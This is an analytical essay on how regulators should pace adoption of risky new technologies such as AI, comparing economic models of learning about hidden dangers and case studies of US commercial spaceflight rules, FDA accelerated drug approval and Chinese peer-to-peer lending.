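Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may carry a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster has a constant chance λ of striking each year. Society starts with a belief μ that the danger is real and lowers this belief as years pass without a disaster.

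If the danger is real, the chance of getting through t years without a disaster is e^(−λt). If there is no danger, quiet years are certain. By Bayes' rule, t quiet years therefore multiply the odds of danger by e^(−λt). Written as a rate of change, this is:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose that μ is 20% and λ is 0.1, so that a real danger would take ten years on average to appear. The odds start at 0.25. Ten quiet years multiply them by about 0.37, which gives 0.092, or a probability of about 8%. After twenty quiet years the probability is about 3%.

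This equation does not include the number of users. Acemoglu and Lensman defend that choice by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it spreads widely.

A sector should then switch if this year's gain is larger than the expected cost of getting stuck. Let O and N be the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and D the yearly damage after a disaster for each unit of new output. In the simplest version of the model, the sector should switch if:

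N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here μλ is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back afterwards. The bracket is the yearly loss from being stuck, which is the old output the sector could have returned to plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate, converts the yearly losses into a present value.

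In their own example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2%, μ at 20% and λ at 0.05. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Applying the condition year by year gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Quiet years | Belief that the danger is real | Share using it, if it grows 2.6% a year | Share using it, if it grows 3.8% a year |
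|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Use starts late and then speeds up. It starts late because the danger is still fairly likely in the early years, and being stuck with the new technology would last far longer than any gain from switching early. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first.

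The long delay also depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains almost nothing at first. But even on the first day, with the belief at 20%, the new technology would have to be more than 25% more productive before the least harmful sector should use it. With faster learning (λ = 0.1), the slower-growing technology would reach full use after about 32 years instead of about 43.

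The table also shows the model's most surprising result, that after the first couple of decades a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly than a slower-growing one. Faster growth raises the benefits, but the model assumes that it raises the damage in proportion. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more. At 2.6% growth, a permanent loss equals about 71 times the first year's loss, and at 3.8% it equals 500 times. Delaying for a few years gives up a small part of that future, while a disaster in a sector stuck with the technology would spoil nearly all of it.

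This result holds only if the damage exceeds the sector's output. When the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster use. The damage must also grow with the technology's power. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, because a better tool does more harm in the wrong hands, but less plausible for driverless cars, which should become safer as they improve. The model also doesn't work for a technology that makes output grow faster than the discount rate, here 4% a year, because the value of the future would then be infinite.

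*Too fast to adjust* (2026) gives a different reason for gradual use, which is that an economy can absorb only so much displacement at a time. In its model, faster growth weakens this case because adjustment costs do not rise with the technology's power. Above a certain growth rate, adopting at once is at least as good as any gradual pace.

Without regulation, firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on use slows every sector down but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to adopt it. They call this a regulatory sandbox,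 though it has no cap on users and no supervised test. Utah's AI prescribing pilots similarly exclude some of the riskiest drugs.

In this model, a tax tailored to each sector should eventually fall to zero only if λ is higher than the technology's growth rate. Otherwise the possible damage grows faster than society's confidence, and the tax should keep rising even though nothing has gone wrong.

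When the working paper appeared in July 2023, the economics blog Marginal Revolution objected that using a technology early in selected areas might speed up learning, and that rival nations strengthen the case for moving fast. Acemoglu and Lensman concede the point about learning and leave it for future work.

### If danger shows only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people must use a technology before anyone can learn whether it is dangerous. His model has two periods. In the first, a regulator picks x, the share of possible use to allow, between 0 and 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. If the technology is dangerous, which has probability μ, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering a real danger by the end of the first period is also x, so allowing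 half of all possible use gives a 50% chance of discovering it. The second period counts for a fraction δ of the first.

Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If learning were impossible, a unit of use would be worth b − μd = 1 − 4μ on average, so use would be worthwhile only if μ were below 0.25.

Now suppose that people can stop using the technology once they know it is dangerous. Allowing full use in the first period is worth:

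b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the second period, in which everyone carries on if the technology is safe and everyone stops if it is not. With these numbers the total is 1.9 − 4.9μ, which is positive as long as μ is below about 0.39. At μ = 0.3, for instance, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. It accepts a small expected loss in order to find out. (The January 2024 draft prints this cut-off with a wrong sign, which would put it at 0.61. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, keeps the general conclusion that learning by use favours speed, especially when use is reversible.)

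If use is irreversible, whoever starts in the first period has to continue in the second. Allowing a share x is then worth:

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is the technology's value if nobody learned anything, with a share x using it in the first period and everyone in the second. The second part is the value of learning. Learning helps only if the danger is real (μ), first-period use reveals it (x), and some people have not started yet (1 − x), since only they can still avoid the harm. Each of them saves d − b.

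Learning therefore has no value if nobody uses the technology, because nobody finds anything out, or if everybody uses it, because the discovery comes too late to protect anyone. At μ = 0.2, allowing no use until the second period is worth 0.18 and allowing full use at once is worth 0.38. The best choice is to allow about 69% of possible use, which is worth 0.43.

The best amount of first-period use depends on μ:

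| Probability of danger (μ) | Nobody can learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.20 | Full | Full | 69% |
| 0.27 | None | Full | 45% |
| 0.35 | None | Full | None |
| 0.45 | None | None | None |

If use is irreversible, full use is best only up to a μ of about 0.15. Above that, the best share falls steadily to about 41% at a μ of about 0.285, then drops straight to zero. A very small trial would not be worth running at that point, because the regulator would be too worried to widen use even if the trial showed no harm.

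*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, says that learning by use turns the case for precaution "on its head". That is true when use is reversible. When use is irreversible, learning leads an initially optimistic regulator to allow less use, 69% instead of full use in the second row of the table. It leads only a moderately pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise have allowed none, to allow more.

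The 69% is a poor guide to the size of a trial because it comes from assuming that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use. For many harms, that chance rises steeply at first and then levels off. By the rule of three, 300,000 users are enough to reveal a harm that affects one in 100,000, which is only 0.1% of a country of 300 million people. Gans's assumption suits harms that appear only once a technology is widespread, such as changes in how students learn when all their classmates use AI.

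In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for a general audience, Gans recommended small experiments that could reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them.

### If developers can test before release

Gans compares learning by use with what he calls lab learning, in which tests have a fixed chance of finding a real danger whether or not anyone is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption. Under lab learning, testing gives no reason to delay reversible use, since people can use the technology while the tests run and stop if the tests find a danger. But use no longer helps regulators learn, so they should allow it in the first period only if its expected benefits in that period exceed its expected harms. With the same numbers, that means a μ below 0.25.

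If use is irreversible, testing can justify waiting. Suppose μ is 0.2 and a test would catch a real danger half the time. Waiting one period and then releasing the technology if the test finds nothing is worth 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the best amount of early use. A test that caught only a third of real dangers would not justify waiting.

Tests work best when a product behaves in the lab as it will in the world, as Gans says of drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A lab test can measure whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but it can't easily show whether a generation of students with AI tutors stops making an effort. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, the danger estimate falls automatically with time, but a real regulator who delays a technology without paying anyone to study it may learn little.

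*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is mainly about the size of a test. A developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or first to a limited group, known in the model as beta testing. The chance of learning something is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of test users, κ is the number that would make learning certain, and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a test with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 25% has a 50% chance. Each additional user therefore raises the chance of learning by less than the one before.

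Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and that the regulator cannot see exactly what developers believe. This weakens economists' usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm, because a developer convinced that its product will never hurt anyone will not be deterred by the tax. They find that a regulator can reach the best outcome in two steps. It first decides whether to permit full release or require a limited test, and after the test it either permits wider release or withdraws the product. Because the regulator makes both decisions itself, it does not need to know what the developer believes.

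When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented this work, many people doubted that a firm would ever hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026. The example shows that a developer may limit a release voluntarily, but not that it would choose the size or length of test that society would want. The paper's result also depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the product after the test.

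### If the firm knows more than the regulator

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops the earlier models' assumption that everyone sees the same evidence. A firm develops a technology in irreversible steps and may learn privately along the way whether it is dangerous. The firm wants to go further than society does, either because it keeps more of the gains or because other people bear some of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything.

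In one of their examples, with numbers added, the firm and society both gain 1 for each unit of development if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, both lose 1 per unit, and society also loses 0.1 times the square of the number of units, so each additional unit does more harm than the last.

The firm expects to gain from every further unit as long as it is more than 50% sure that the technology is safe, so if it is 60% sure, it will expand as far as it can. Society, with the same 60% belief, would do best to stop at 2.5 units. It should expect to lose 2 at 10 units and 90 at 50 units. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, meaning that the firm is hopeful enough to continue but society, with the same information, would want to stop.

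A regulator cannot tell how sure a firm is that its technology is safe by watching it continue, since a firm that is 60% sure continues and so does one that is 99% sure. Asking does not help either, because both would say they were 99% sure. But a decision to stop is informative. If a firm that bears only part of the harm thinks the technology is too dangerous to develop further, society would agree.

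Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that does best for society in the worst case, whatever the firm turns out to learn. They prove that the regulator can achieve this by letting the firm develop freely up to a hard limit. The regulator should not tax additional development below the limit, because a tax could make the firm stop for the wrong reason. In the 2024 version, the firm also pays a fixed fee to take part, but the fee does not affect how far it goes.

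The regulator sets the limit roughly where it would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own evidence. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing and goes up to the limit, and society does as well as the regulator's evidence allows. If the firm learns something bad, it may stop earlier, and society does better.

Without a limit, the worst case is a long period without bad news. Suppose the firm is 40% sure the technology is safe, which is too little to continue. It then runs a test that would reveal a real danger half the time, and the test finds nothing. The firm is now about 57% sure. Its reasoning is correct, but it will now develop the technology as far as it can, though society would want it to stop at about 1.7 units. There is still a 43% chance that the technology is dangerous, and the harm grows with every step. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that learning is worst for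 society when bad news could arrive at any time and its absence keeps the firm just confident enough to go on. With no limit, society's expected losses can become arbitrarily large. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as pandemics and market crashes.

If the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the limit as its own belief changes. It should ignore the firm's confidence, because it cannot tell whether that confidence is well founded. The drawback is that the limit holds back even a firm with excellent private evidence that the technology is safe. Such a firm has a good reason to produce evidence the regulator can check, though in the model its knowledge stays private.

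*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use and learning by waiting in one model. The best guarantee now comes from a cap on the technology's growth in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives from either source. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that this is the only rule with the best guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep at every later stage. Under a more complicated rule, the regulator might later want to change the terms, and a firm that expected this could change its behaviour to get better terms. The proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. A real regulator may find it harder to keep a cap in place once the technology has millions of users and investors who want the cap lifted.

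In 2023 a group of public figures called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems until people were confident that the risks were manageable. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that in hindsight this "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The learning is a strong reason, but the absence of significant harm is the kind of evidence that their model warns against relying on when harms are rare and extreme.

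Some economists would rather make firms pay for harm after it happens. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models two competing versions of a technology, either of which may be harmful, and finds that liability often does better than advance restrictions. A firm that expects to pay for harm will take the risk into account without the regulator having to estimate it. Banning one version also stops people from learning about it. If both versions have a 20% chance of being harmful and each gets half the use, a period with no observed harm lowers both chances to about 11%. If one version gets all the use, the same period lowers its chance to zero and leaves the other's at 20%.

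Liability works less well under the assumptions of the other two models. An over-optimistic developer will not expect to pay, and as Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, a firm cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The choice between liability and a hard limit therefore depends largely on how bad the worst case is, since a company can compensate a few injured passengers but could not pay for a pandemic.

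### Which technologies fit which model

Chlorofluorocarbons fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning fairly well. Chemists learned from studying the chemicals' reactions that they destroy ozone, and selling more spray cans would not have sped up the discovery. Researchers can also test whether an AI model helps someone carry out a cyberattack without any public users. For dangers of this kind, holding back use while researchers work sacrifices little knowledge and can prevent a lot of harm.

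Driverless cars are closer to Gans's model. Test drives alone cannot establish their safety, and Waymo's trouble with school buses appeared only in ordinary service. Their use is also fairly reversible, although deaths are not. M-Pesa fits the model too, since most of its failures were easy to see and its customers could have got their money back. Gans's argument for letting people use the technology early is good in both cases.

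The irreversible version fits smartphones, because no regulator could have taken them back once drivers were using them. It also fits AI models whose weights anyone can download, and a regulator might prefer a developer to offer such a model as an online service first.

Cruise had the kind of private knowledge that Koh and Sanguanmoo model, because its employees knew about the dragging before California's regulators did. The federal cap on exempted driverless cars works something like a speed limit, but it does not change with the evidence, and a company can avoid it by certifying its own car, as Tesla did.

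Utah's staged prescribing pilots come closer to an adaptive limit, although the companies report much of the evidence themselves and the last stage has no cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result suggests that the state should collect more of the evidence itself and keep a cap, which it could raise whenever that evidence improved.

Many technologies fit more than one model. With driverless cars, use reveals the danger and the company usually sees it first, so the arguments for early use and for a limit both apply. The 2026 speed-limit model covers that combination, but it does not specify how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and who should decide it, to democratic debate.

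All three basic models also assume that the danger is fixed and that people gradually learn about it, but software updates can change the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, one quiet year lowers the estimated probability of danger only from 20% to about 19%. If a company replaced its AI system every year and each new system carried a fresh 20% risk, the estimate would never fall much below 20%, however many quiet years passed. In that case, a regulator could justify widening use only if experience with one version were evidence about the next.

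## Ending the observation period: commercial spaceflight and provisional drug approval

Koh and Sanguanmoo's ideal regulator revises its limit whenever new evidence arrives. Legislators more often set an end date for the observation period and then have to decide what to do when it comes. In 2004 Congress banned most federal rules on the safety of people aboard private spacecraft for eight years, so that companies could develop their vehicles first. It has since extended the ban eight times, most recently to 1 January 2028.

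The first private crewed spaceflight took place in June 2004. That December, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act extended the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) authority over launches to cover the safety of the people on board, but postponed most of its power to write rules protecting them. Officials and companies call this delay the learning period.

The FAA still licenses every commercial launch, and the company must show that the launch will not endanger people on the ground. Some of the rules that protect the public also protect the people on board. A pilot who faints could lose control of the spacecraft, so the FAA requires crew training, life support and fire suppression. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, a company must also complete a test flight before it carries passengers. But the FAA cannot require an escape system, for example, just to make passengers safer.

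### Consent in place of rules

Instead, the company must tell passengers in writing, before taking their money, that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must describe the risks, including the possibility of unknown hazards, and give the safety record of its own vehicle and of others that have carried people to space. Passengers can ask questions before they sign a consent form. The FAA checks all this before launch.

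Passengers also waive their claims against the company, its contractors and the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). A space company therefore faces much less legal risk than the companies in Utah's prescribing pilots, although a fatal accident would scare off customers.

Ligor and Becker, of RAND, argue that passengers may not have enough information to judge the risk. By May 2025 American companies had made 36 licensed or permitted suborbital flights (which reach space but do not orbit the Earth) with people aboard, and one had ended in a death. That record is consistent with a fatal accident rate of one flight in ten or one in a thousand. The FAA has more expertise than a passenger, but it has to judge the risk from the same 36 flights.

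Congress left one exception, which lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a death or serious injury, or has contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The FAA must describe the event when it issues the rule. The event must have happened on a licensed or permitted human spaceflight, so the explosion of an empty rocket would not count, even if it exposed a fault that could kill a crew.

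The exception has come up once, in October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight over California, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and did not recommend a new rule, and the FAA did not issue one. The exception allowed the FAA to act but did not require it to. A trigger would have required some response to the crash, even if only a public explanation of why the FAA saw no need for a rule.

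### Eight extensions

The bar was originally due to end on 23 December 2012. The notes to the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* record every change since.

| Date of the law | What the law was mainly for | New end of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | Funding and running the FAA | 1 October 2015 |
| 30 September 2015 | Short extension of aviation programmes | 1 April 2016 |
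| 25 November 2015 | Commercial space | 1 October 2023 |
| 30 September 2023 | Temporary government funding | 1 January 2024 |
| 26 December 2023 | Short extension of aviation programmes | 9 March 2024 |
| 8 March 2024 | Short extension of aviation programmes | 11 May 2024 |
| 16 May 2024 | Funding and running the FAA | 1 January 2025 |
| 23 December 2024 | Defence | 1 January 2028 |

Only one of these laws was mainly about space. The others were large bills that Congress had to pass for other reasons, so extending the bar took one line and hardly any political effort. If the 2028 date holds, a bar first set to last eight years will have lasted 23.

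The bar lapsed for five days in May 2024. The FAA was then free to propose rules, but the gap was too short to be useful because the agency needs years to write a rule.

### Too few flights

SpaceNews reports that Congress extended the learning period in its early years because companies were flying so few people that the FAA had little experience on which to base rules. Companies made 15 licensed or permitted commercial flights with people aboard from 2004 to the end of 2020, and another 27 by June 2024. The total reached 51 by May 2025. In *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted one such operation in 2020 and 12 in 2023.

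When NASA hires a company to carry its astronauts, it requires a design whose estimated chance of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270. By the rule of three, confirming that figure from experience would take about 810 flights without a loss, or 67 years at the 2023 flight rate. NASA therefore relies on an engineering analysis of what could go wrong.

Suborbital passenger flights have since become scarcer. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that Blue Origin, which had carried 98 people on ten-minute trips to the edge of space, was suspending them for at least two years, so they will not resume until after the learning period is due to end. Virgin Galactic planned to begin commercial service with a new spaceplane in 2026, but The Space Review reports that its schedule has slipped.

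With so few flights, the FAA should want to learn as much as possible from each one, including from faults that hurt nobody, but the industry has no common system for reporting such faults. The companies have several reasons, which the FAA listed for legislators in *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* (2023). Congress has not protected the confidentiality of their safety data as it has for airlines. A company that admits a problem may also put off investors, and rivals could learn for free from its expensive failures.

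These are understandable reasons for a company to keep quiet, but the secrecy undermines the case for a learning period. In 2022 the FAA hired RAND to judge whether the industry was ready for rules. Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* that they could not directly assess individual companies' safety practices, because the companies treated the information as proprietary. After 18 years, the companies had presumably learned a lot about flying people safely, but an independent reviewer hired by the regulator could not find out what they had learned.

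### Indicators without numbers

In 2015 Congress asked for metrics that would show when the industry and the government were ready to move on. The FAA answered in 2017 with a list of readiness indicators in three groups:

- the industry itself, including why people fly, how many companies there are, and whether insurers will cover flights
- the industry's progress in sharing safety data, writing voluntary standards and complying with them
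- the government's own authority and expertise

Most of the indicators begin with "the extent to which". Two examples are the extent to which there is evidence of unsafe operations and the extent to which companies have agreed on standards in high-priority areas. The FAA set no threshold for readiness on any of the indicators. It said it wanted to leave Congress as much flexibility as possible, and later acknowledged that the indicators had no measurable metrics.

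The list of readiness indicators was supposed to help Congress decide whether to end the learning period. But one indicator of the government's readiness is the status of the learning period itself, so the government scores as readier once the period has ended.

Because the list has no pass marks, it can support either answer. The FAA used it to conclude in 2019 that nobody was ready and in 2023 that everybody was. Flights had increased in between, but nobody had said beforehand how many would be enough. The FAA's industry advisory committee considered the same facts in 2023 and thought that readiness "could take decades". Ligor and colleagues found the metrics too vague for a scientifically valid assessment. The people they interviewed struggled to name a clear threshold for ending the bar on rules, and most thought that some parts of the business might be ready for regulation before others.

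Legion Health's pass mark in Utah, 98% agreement with physicians, is an example of a usable indicator. Even if someone thinks it is too low, it will be clear afterwards whether the company reached it.

### Waiting for voluntary standards

Companies were also supposed to agree on their own technical standards, which the FAA would consider when it wrote rules, but they have agreed on few. GAO calls progress on standards for human safety slow, and the FAA says it is "not as advanced as expected". Engineers who know enough to write a standard are busy building their employers' vehicles. The vehicles also differ a great deal. One company flies a winged spaceplane, and others fly capsules on rockets.

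The companies want standards to mature before the government writes rules. The FAA thinks there are so few standards partly because there are no rules, so nobody has set the level of performance that a standard would help a company reach. Ligor and colleagues did not find that the moratorium had supported the development of standards.

The FAA seems to me more persuasive on this point.

Two decades without rules have produced few standards. Companies have little reason to hurry under this arrangement, because finishing the standards would remove one of their main arguments against regulation. There is no evidence that they have delayed on purpose, and a shortage of engineers' time would explain much of the delay.

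### The argument over 2028

Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the bar expire, continuing work on voluntary standards, convening a committee to collect the industry's advice and giving the FAA more money and staff. They did not propose particular rules or say when the FAA should issue them. The FAA agreed that the bar should end. It planned rules that would set required results and let each company choose how to achieve them. It expected the rules to take about five years from April 2023, when it set up the committee.

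That committee, made up of industry representatives and other experts, disagreed in its April 2025 report. It described the industry as still in an early phase and found no urgent need for a new framework. It thought slow progress on standards was natural in a field that had grown little and was still learning. A senior SpaceX executive had told the Senate in 2023 that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and delay technology that would make flights safer.

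This is a serious objection when designs still vary so much. A rule based on capsules might make no sense for a spaceplane. But NASA set safety requirements for SpaceX's capsule during the learning period, and private passengers now fly in the same type of capsule. NASA was paying for the service and could insist on them, whereas a tourist has little bargaining power. The example still shows that a government agency can set a demanding standard for a new spacecraft without stopping its development.

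The companies' doubts about the FAA's capacity are also well founded. GAO found that the agency had too few suitable candidates for four of the ten human spaceflight jobs it was trying to fill. The delay has done little visible harm so far. No passenger or government astronaut has died on a commercial flight, and the people at risk chose to go.

In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) still gave 1 January 2028 as the end of the bar and listed another extension among Congress's options. The FAA now has no formal body for taking the industry's advice, because its committee disbanded after reporting and the agency closed its older advisory committee in 2025.

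If the bar ends, rules will not follow quickly. The FAA's five-year estimate included about 18 months for the committee's work, which is finished, so the remaining steps could take until the middle of 2031. A fatal accident could speed up the process, but the FAA would then be writing rules under public pressure. The Congressional Research Service describes some people who would prefer rules developed more slowly with companies' input.

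### Selling a drug before the proof is in

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets companies sell some products while evidence is still missing, but it specifies what evidence is needed and requires the company to produce it. Normally, a company must show that a drug helps patients before selling it. In 1992, when people with AIDS were dying before long trials could finish, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses.

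Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might qualify by shrinking tumours, though patients want to live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps them do so. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

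Many of these trials have run late. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2022 that the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications by the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs whose trials were late.

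Provisional approval can make a drug's confirmatory trial harder to run, because once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have little reason to join a study that may give them a placebo. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in February 2011. Its confirmatory trial recruited most of its participants in Russia and Ukraine, and in 2019 it showed no benefit. The company argued that the women in the trial had been at lower risk than American patients.

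In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. By then Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including about four after the trial failed.

Patients can also resist the withdrawal of a provisionally approved drug. Midodrine, a treatment for dangerously low blood pressure on standing up, won accelerated approval in 1996. By 2010 nobody had confirmed its benefit to the FDA's satisfaction, and the agency proposed withdrawing it. About 100,000 Americans had received prescriptions for it in 2009. After patients and doctors protested, the FDA kept it on the market while it sought new trials. The patients may well have been right that the drug helped them, but it had been approved on the understanding that later trials would test this.

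Cancer drugs have a better but still mixed record. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals granted to cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017 in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). After more than five years, 29 had become regular approvals, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10, and 7 were unresolved. Only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. However, the time from approval to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6.

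### What the 2022 law changed

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The agency can now require a company to have its trial under way before approval. It must set the trial's conditions, including target dates, by the time it approves the drug. The company must report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now a violation of the law. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter procedure that lets the company meet the FDA's leaders and appeal in writing.

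Starting the confirmatory trial early should help because companies can recruit patients before the drug is on sale. FDA officials found that withdrawing a failed cancer drug took under four years if the trial was already running at approval, and more than seven years if it was not. Companies that start early may also be better organised, so the trial's timing probably does not explain the whole gap.

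The FDA has used the new power to delay an approval. In March 2024 it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was patient enrollment in its confirmatory trials.

The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Patients who took Pepaxto in its confirmatory trial seemed to die sooner than those on another drug. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it seven months later, in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. It was an easy test because the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States.

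Older approvals still take a long time to resolve. Ocaliva, a liver drug approved in 2016, stayed on the American market until its maker withdrew it at the FDA's request in September 2025. The company had abandoned the confirmatory trial years earlier, partly because patients could get the drug without enrolling.

### If nobody acts

Both arrangements have a deadline, but they differ in who has to produce evidence. A drug company must show that its drug works, and a failed trial gives the FDA a reason to withdraw approval. Space companies do not have to show anything about passenger safety by 2028, so the FAA will have to justify each rule it proposes, usually with a cost-benefit analysis, using data that companies mostly keep private.

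Commercial spaceflights and provisionally approved drugs both stay on sale if no one acts. The ban on spaceflight rules will end unless Congress extends it, but companies can keep flying passengers as before while the FAA starts writing them. A drug whose trial is late stays in pharmacies until the FDA acts to withdraw it.

Other schemes put the risk of inaction on the company.

| | Who must produce evidence | What happens if nobody acts at the deadline |
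|---|---|---|
| US spaceflight learning period | The FAA, to justify a rule | The FAA may begin writing rules and flights continue |
| US accelerated drug approval | The company | The drug stays on sale |
| European conditional drug approval | The company | Permission to sell lapses |
| Utah's AI prescribing pilots | The company | The rule applies to the company again |

If commercial spaceflight worked like the last two, a company would lose permission to carry paying passengers on a set date unless the FAA had approved its safety case. Companies would then want the standards finished and have good reason to share their data. But a slow or understaffed agency could ground a safe spacecraft by not reviewing its safety case in time. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a company keep flying while the FAA considers a complete application.

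An automatic lapse does not guarantee that regulators will examine the evidence closely either. A European conditional approval lapses after one year unless regulators renew it. From 2006 to 2016, the scheme's first ten years, 30 drugs received one, and regulators revoked none of them. Companies had confirmed the benefit of some of those drugs, but more than half were still waiting for full approval. Officials deciding whether to renew an approval face the same pressure from patients and companies as officials deciding whether to withdraw one, and anyone setting a deadline for a newer technology such as AI should expect it too. Annual renewal does at least require the company to report on its missing evidence and an official to sign off on the delay.

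## When observation came too late: peer-to-peer lending in China and e-cigarettes in the United States

American space and drug companies knew how their observation periods were supposed to end. Online lenders in China and e-cigarette makers in the United States grew for years without a plan for ending observation, and neither government capped the number of users or set a trigger for regulation. Chinese officials acted late largely because they knew little about the lenders. American officials had good yearly figures on teenage vaping, but at first they had no rules to apply, and once they had some, they postponed them.

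### China's online lenders

In peer-to-peer lending, a website matches savers with people or small firms that want a loan. The saver bears the loss if the borrower does not repay, and the platform earns fees for checking borrowers and collecting repayments. China's first platform, PPDAI, opened in 2007, and the government issued no rules for the industry until July 2015.

Ding, Kavuri and Milne (2021), in *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending*, give two reasons why Chinese officials waited to regulate. Small and medium-sized firms provided about 70% of employment but got few loans, because state-owned banks preferred to lend to state-owned companies, and officials seem to have hoped that the platforms would fill the gap. Officials also thought the risk was small. Even in 2018 the industry's loans equalled only 0.3% of banks' assets, and the government expected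 to close the industry in the worst case. Kenya's central bank was also reassured by M-Pesa's small share of payments, but it received monthly figures and knew where customers' money was.

Savers joined quickly. Banks paid them about 3.3% a year, while most platforms offered between 12% and 24%. The number of platforms grew from 50 in 2011 to 200 in 2012.

| Year | Platforms operating | Lending in the year | Platforms newly failed or in trouble | Investors newly caught in them |
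|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 800 | $5.5 billion | No figure | No figure |
| 2014 | 1,575 | $23.8 billion | 395, including earlier years | 63,000, including earlier years |
| 2015 | 2,595 | $97.6 billion | 1,291 | 209,000 |
| 2016 | 2,448 | $201.3 billion | 1,721 | 182,000 |
| 2017 | About 2,000 | $327.8 billion | 722 | 122,000 |
| 2018 | 1,021 | $207.6 billion | 1,288 | 1,578,000 |

These figures are rough. The counts of platforms and failures come from Wangdai Zhijia, a private web portal, and the lending totals come from a research centre in Cambridge. The portal's own lending total for 2016 is about 50% higher than the centre's. Caixin Global's *Charts of the Day* (2019) puts the peak at more than 3,600 platforms, in November 2015.

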